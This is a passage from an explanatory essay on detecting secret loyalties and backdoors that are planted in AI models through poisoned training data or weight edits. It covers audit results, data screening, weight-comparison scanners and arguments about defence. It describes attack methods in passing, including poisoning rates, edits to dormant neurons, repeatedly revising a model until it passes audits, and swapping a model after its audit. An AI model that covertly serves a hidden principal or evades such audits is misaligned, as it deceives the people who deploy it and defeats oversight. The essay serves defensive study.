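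In January 2026, Tom Davidson wrote in Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* that audits of this kind could probably catch a secret loyalty in today's models. Lamerton and Roger's results count against that for narrow loyalties. Davidson may still be right about models that pursue a hidden goal all the time, because auditors would have more chances to notice it. He describes loyalties that wait for a password as very hard for audits to catch. Pistillo and colleagues also report that standard tests have recently failed to distinguish models in normal use from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned.

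These audits are also hard to interpret because loyal models act unreliably outside their training conditions. In Petri's conversations, the models often failed to act even when the condition held. Lamerton and Roger think a well-resourced attacker with better data could make a loyalty more reliable. That would be worse for the victims, but it might make the loyalty easier to find.

### Checking the training data

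Lamerton and Roger had more success checking the training data. They trained three further models on data in which 12.5, 6.25 or 3.125 per cent of the examples were poisoned. They drew 100 random examples from each mixture and asked an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate how concerning each one was. Of the examples with the highest rating, five of seven were poisoned in the 12.5 per cent mixture, three of five in the 6.25 per cent mixture and one of three in the 3.125 per cent mixture.

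A single flagged example can be enough to start an investigation. This matters because questioning these three models was almost useless. Even when the questioner had the principal's name, at most one reply in 150 revealed the loyalty.

The samples were very small, and a real attacker might use much less poison. In each sample, two harmless examples also received the top rating, so the false-alarm rate was about 2 per cent. That rate is manageable for a million training conversations, where about 20,000 would need checking, but unworkable for the far larger collection of text used at the start of a model's training. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a collection of 100 trillion tokens, which would produce about 1.7 billion false alarms if its documents averaged 1,150 tokens.

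Filtering that collection is also difficult. Banerjee and Aarne start from research in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. Even if a filter catches 99.9 per cent of poisoned documents, an attacker can succeed by planting 1,000 times as many, which would still be only about 0.0003 per cent of the text.

Instilling a loyalty may take many more poisoned examples than instilling a simple backdoor. Lamerton and Roger's fixed-phrase backdoor worked fully after fewer than 1,000 examples, whereas their narrow loyalty needed about 60,000 to reach 70 per cent. The developer therefore has a better chance of noticing the contractor's kind of loyalty than a password backdoor that locks accounts.

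Poisoned training data does not have to look suspicious, though. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes an experiment by Draganov and colleagues in which a model that had been told to love the United Kingdom answered ordinary questions. The researchers removed every obvious reference to the country, then trained other companies' models on the answers. Those models still became more favourable to the United Kingdom. An AI judge that knew exactly how the attack worked couldn't prevent it. Nobody has shown that the method can produce a plan to seize a country, which goes much further than fondness for one.

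### Checking the weights

Microsoft's Lazarus study of November 2026 concerns an attacker who edits a finished model. Neurons are the small units inside a model that respond to particular patterns, and some are hardly ever active. According to Help Net Security, the researchers planted a backdoor by changing fewer than ten of these dormant neurons. The altered neurons responded to a trigger, such as a change of date, by making the model issue the attacker's command. The model passed normal tests until the trigger appeared.

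The reliable way to detect such an edit is to compare the model's weights with the originals. This can work even if a customer has legitimately adapted the model, because ordinary further training changes many weights slightly, whereas planting neurons changes a few by a lot. Microsoft recommends comparing the weights before deployment and after every update. It also found that advanced AI agents could spot suspicious edits, but one of its researchers, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, says no scan can prove a model safe.

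Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at Exabeam, objects that Microsoft's article gives no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs for these AI auditors. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, he adds that catching experimental edits doesn't show that a scanner would catch an attacker's edits designed to evade it.

The first objection applies more to the article than to the research behind it. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) notes that the Lazarus paper, by Zeng and colleagues, does report detection tests, some without the original weights, and that the detectors raised some false alarms. False-alarm rates matter a great deal in practice. If one model in 10,000 is compromised and a scanner wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean ones, it will raise about 100 false alarms for every real case. Kirkwood's other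 objection still stands, because an attacker who can obtain the scanner can practise evading it.

Comparison with the original, like a digital signature, is no help if somebody planted the loyalty during training, because the original then contains it.

Microsoft's earlier scanner, from February 2026, does not need an original model. It relies partly on the fact that compromised models tend to memorise the data used to plant the backdoor. The scanner extracts fragments of that data from the model, then tests which ones behave like triggers. Microsoft tried it on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights and reports a low false-positive rate.

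This scanner needs the weights, so a ministry that uses the model over the internet can't run it. The scanner also works best when the trigger always produces the same response, so it might find a command that locks accounts but would be less likely to find a loyalty that tilts each briefing differently. A ministry with the weights is therefore better protected against the deputy minister's simplest plan than against the contractor.

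### Why an audit before deployment helps against both plots

Before deployment, the deputy minister's model and the contractor's could be the same file. An auditor who finds the loyalty at that stage doesn't need to know whether somebody plans to use 1,000 copies or three. The auditor is also working before any contracts have been stolen or accounts locked, and has weeks to look, whereas officials have perhaps an hour during a coup.

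Later checks are more specialised. Reading more procurement documents might catch the contractor but will do little to stop a coup, and a faster shutdown won't help with two years of slightly biased briefings. An audit with a 30 per cent chance of finding the loyalty removes 30 per cent of the risk from either plot. If it finds the loyalty, it also catches the principal before he has learned anything from using the model.

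An audit protects a ministry only if the ministry runs the model that the auditor tested. Forethought's note lists three protections for developers to use: preventing anyone from swapping a deployed model for another, auditing the trained model, and keeping a tamper-proof record of all the training data. In January, Davidson suspected that the leading companies were doing only the audits. If so, an attacker could wait for the audit to finish and then replace the model with an untested one. Comparing the two models' hashes is an easy way to detect the swap, provided the attacker isn't the one comparing them.

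Each update needs another audit, because it may introduce a loyalty that the previous version didn't have. A ministry must also repeat the tests with its own instructions and tools.

### Is an intentional loyalty easier to find than an accident?

Banerjee argues that secret loyalties are strictly easier to defend against than accidental misalignment, in which training gives a model harmful goals that nobody intended. He gives five reasons, which are stronger for some plots than for others.

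**Defenders may learn to detect a planted loyalty by planting one themselves.** If they can work out how an attacker would do it, they can use the same method and study the traces. Banerjee calls this a weak claim, meaning only that such traces might exist. Lazarus supports the claim, because Microsoft built the backdoor and learned that large changes to a few neurons were a sign of it. Lamerton and Roger also built their own loyal models, but audits by conversation failed when auditors didn't have the principal's name. Lamerton and Roger didn't examine the models' internal activity, where they think auditors might do better.

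However, an attacker, unlike an accident, can keep changing a model until it passes the audit. Forethought's note suggests that developers may need to keep some details of their audits secret for this reason. It is therefore doubtful that loyalties are *strictly* easier to defend against than accidents, even if they are easier in most cases.

**Defenders can watch people's messages to AI systems.** Banerjee expects attackers to have an AI system do the technical work of planting a loyalty. A person would have to instruct that system in fairly plain language, and those instructions are easier to monitor than everything an advanced AI system does. His argument is about planting a loyalty. Applying it to activation is an inference, and only works for plots in which somebody sends the model messages. Monitoring might expose a contractor who sends instructions every month, but a model that acts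 on a date or on its own judgement needs no message. Company executives may also be able to bypass the monitoring.

**Different companies' models probably won't share a loyalty.** Accidental misalignment, though, might affect every company that uses similar training methods. If a ministry's model favors a contractor and a second company's model keeps ranking that contractor lower on the same bids, the ministry has a reason to investigate. Having several suppliers would also limit a coup.

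Suppose the ministry uses three suppliers, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being compromised. The chance that at least one of its models is compromised is 27 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if it uses a single supplier. But the chance that two or more are compromised is only 2.8 per cent, and those models would probably serve different principals and disagree. Using three suppliers therefore makes the ministry more likely to have a compromised model, but also much more likely to notice it.

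This protection fails if one company's model becomes so much better that nobody uses the others, or if one principal compromises several companies. Poisoned public data may make it easier to compromise several companies than Banerjee suggests. In his scenario with Aarne, the attackers poison public code repositories, which several developers might use for training. If there were a 5 per cent chance that the same poison reached all three suppliers, the chance of two or more compromised models would rise to nearly 8 per cent, and this time the compromised models might well agree with each other.

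**Catching a loyalty can also remove the attacker.** If investigators trace a loyalty to an engineer, the developer can dismiss her, report her to the police and retrain the model with more confidence. If the loyalty arose by accident, there is nobody to dismiss, and the next training run may produce it again. Banerjee accepts that removing the attacker works less well against governments, which are hard to prosecute or keep out of a network. If the contractor paid the engineer and investigators never find out, he can pay somebody else. Investigators also should not assume that the person a model is loyal to is responsible, since an enemy of the deputy minister could plant a loyalty to him to ruin him.

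**The number of plausible principals is limited.** This is probably the most useful of the five reasons, because Lamerton and Roger's audits found nothing until the auditor had a name. There is no comparable list of ways training might go wrong by accident. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* warns that each name takes a lot of work to test properly, since favouritism may appear only in certain situations and auditors have to distinguish it from chance.

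The deputy minister might just make Banerjee's list of 25 priority names, but a defence contractor almost certainly wouldn't. The developer has no reason to test for the contractor, and an outside auditor may never have heard of him. The procurement office has a much better list because it knows which companies have bid for its contracts.
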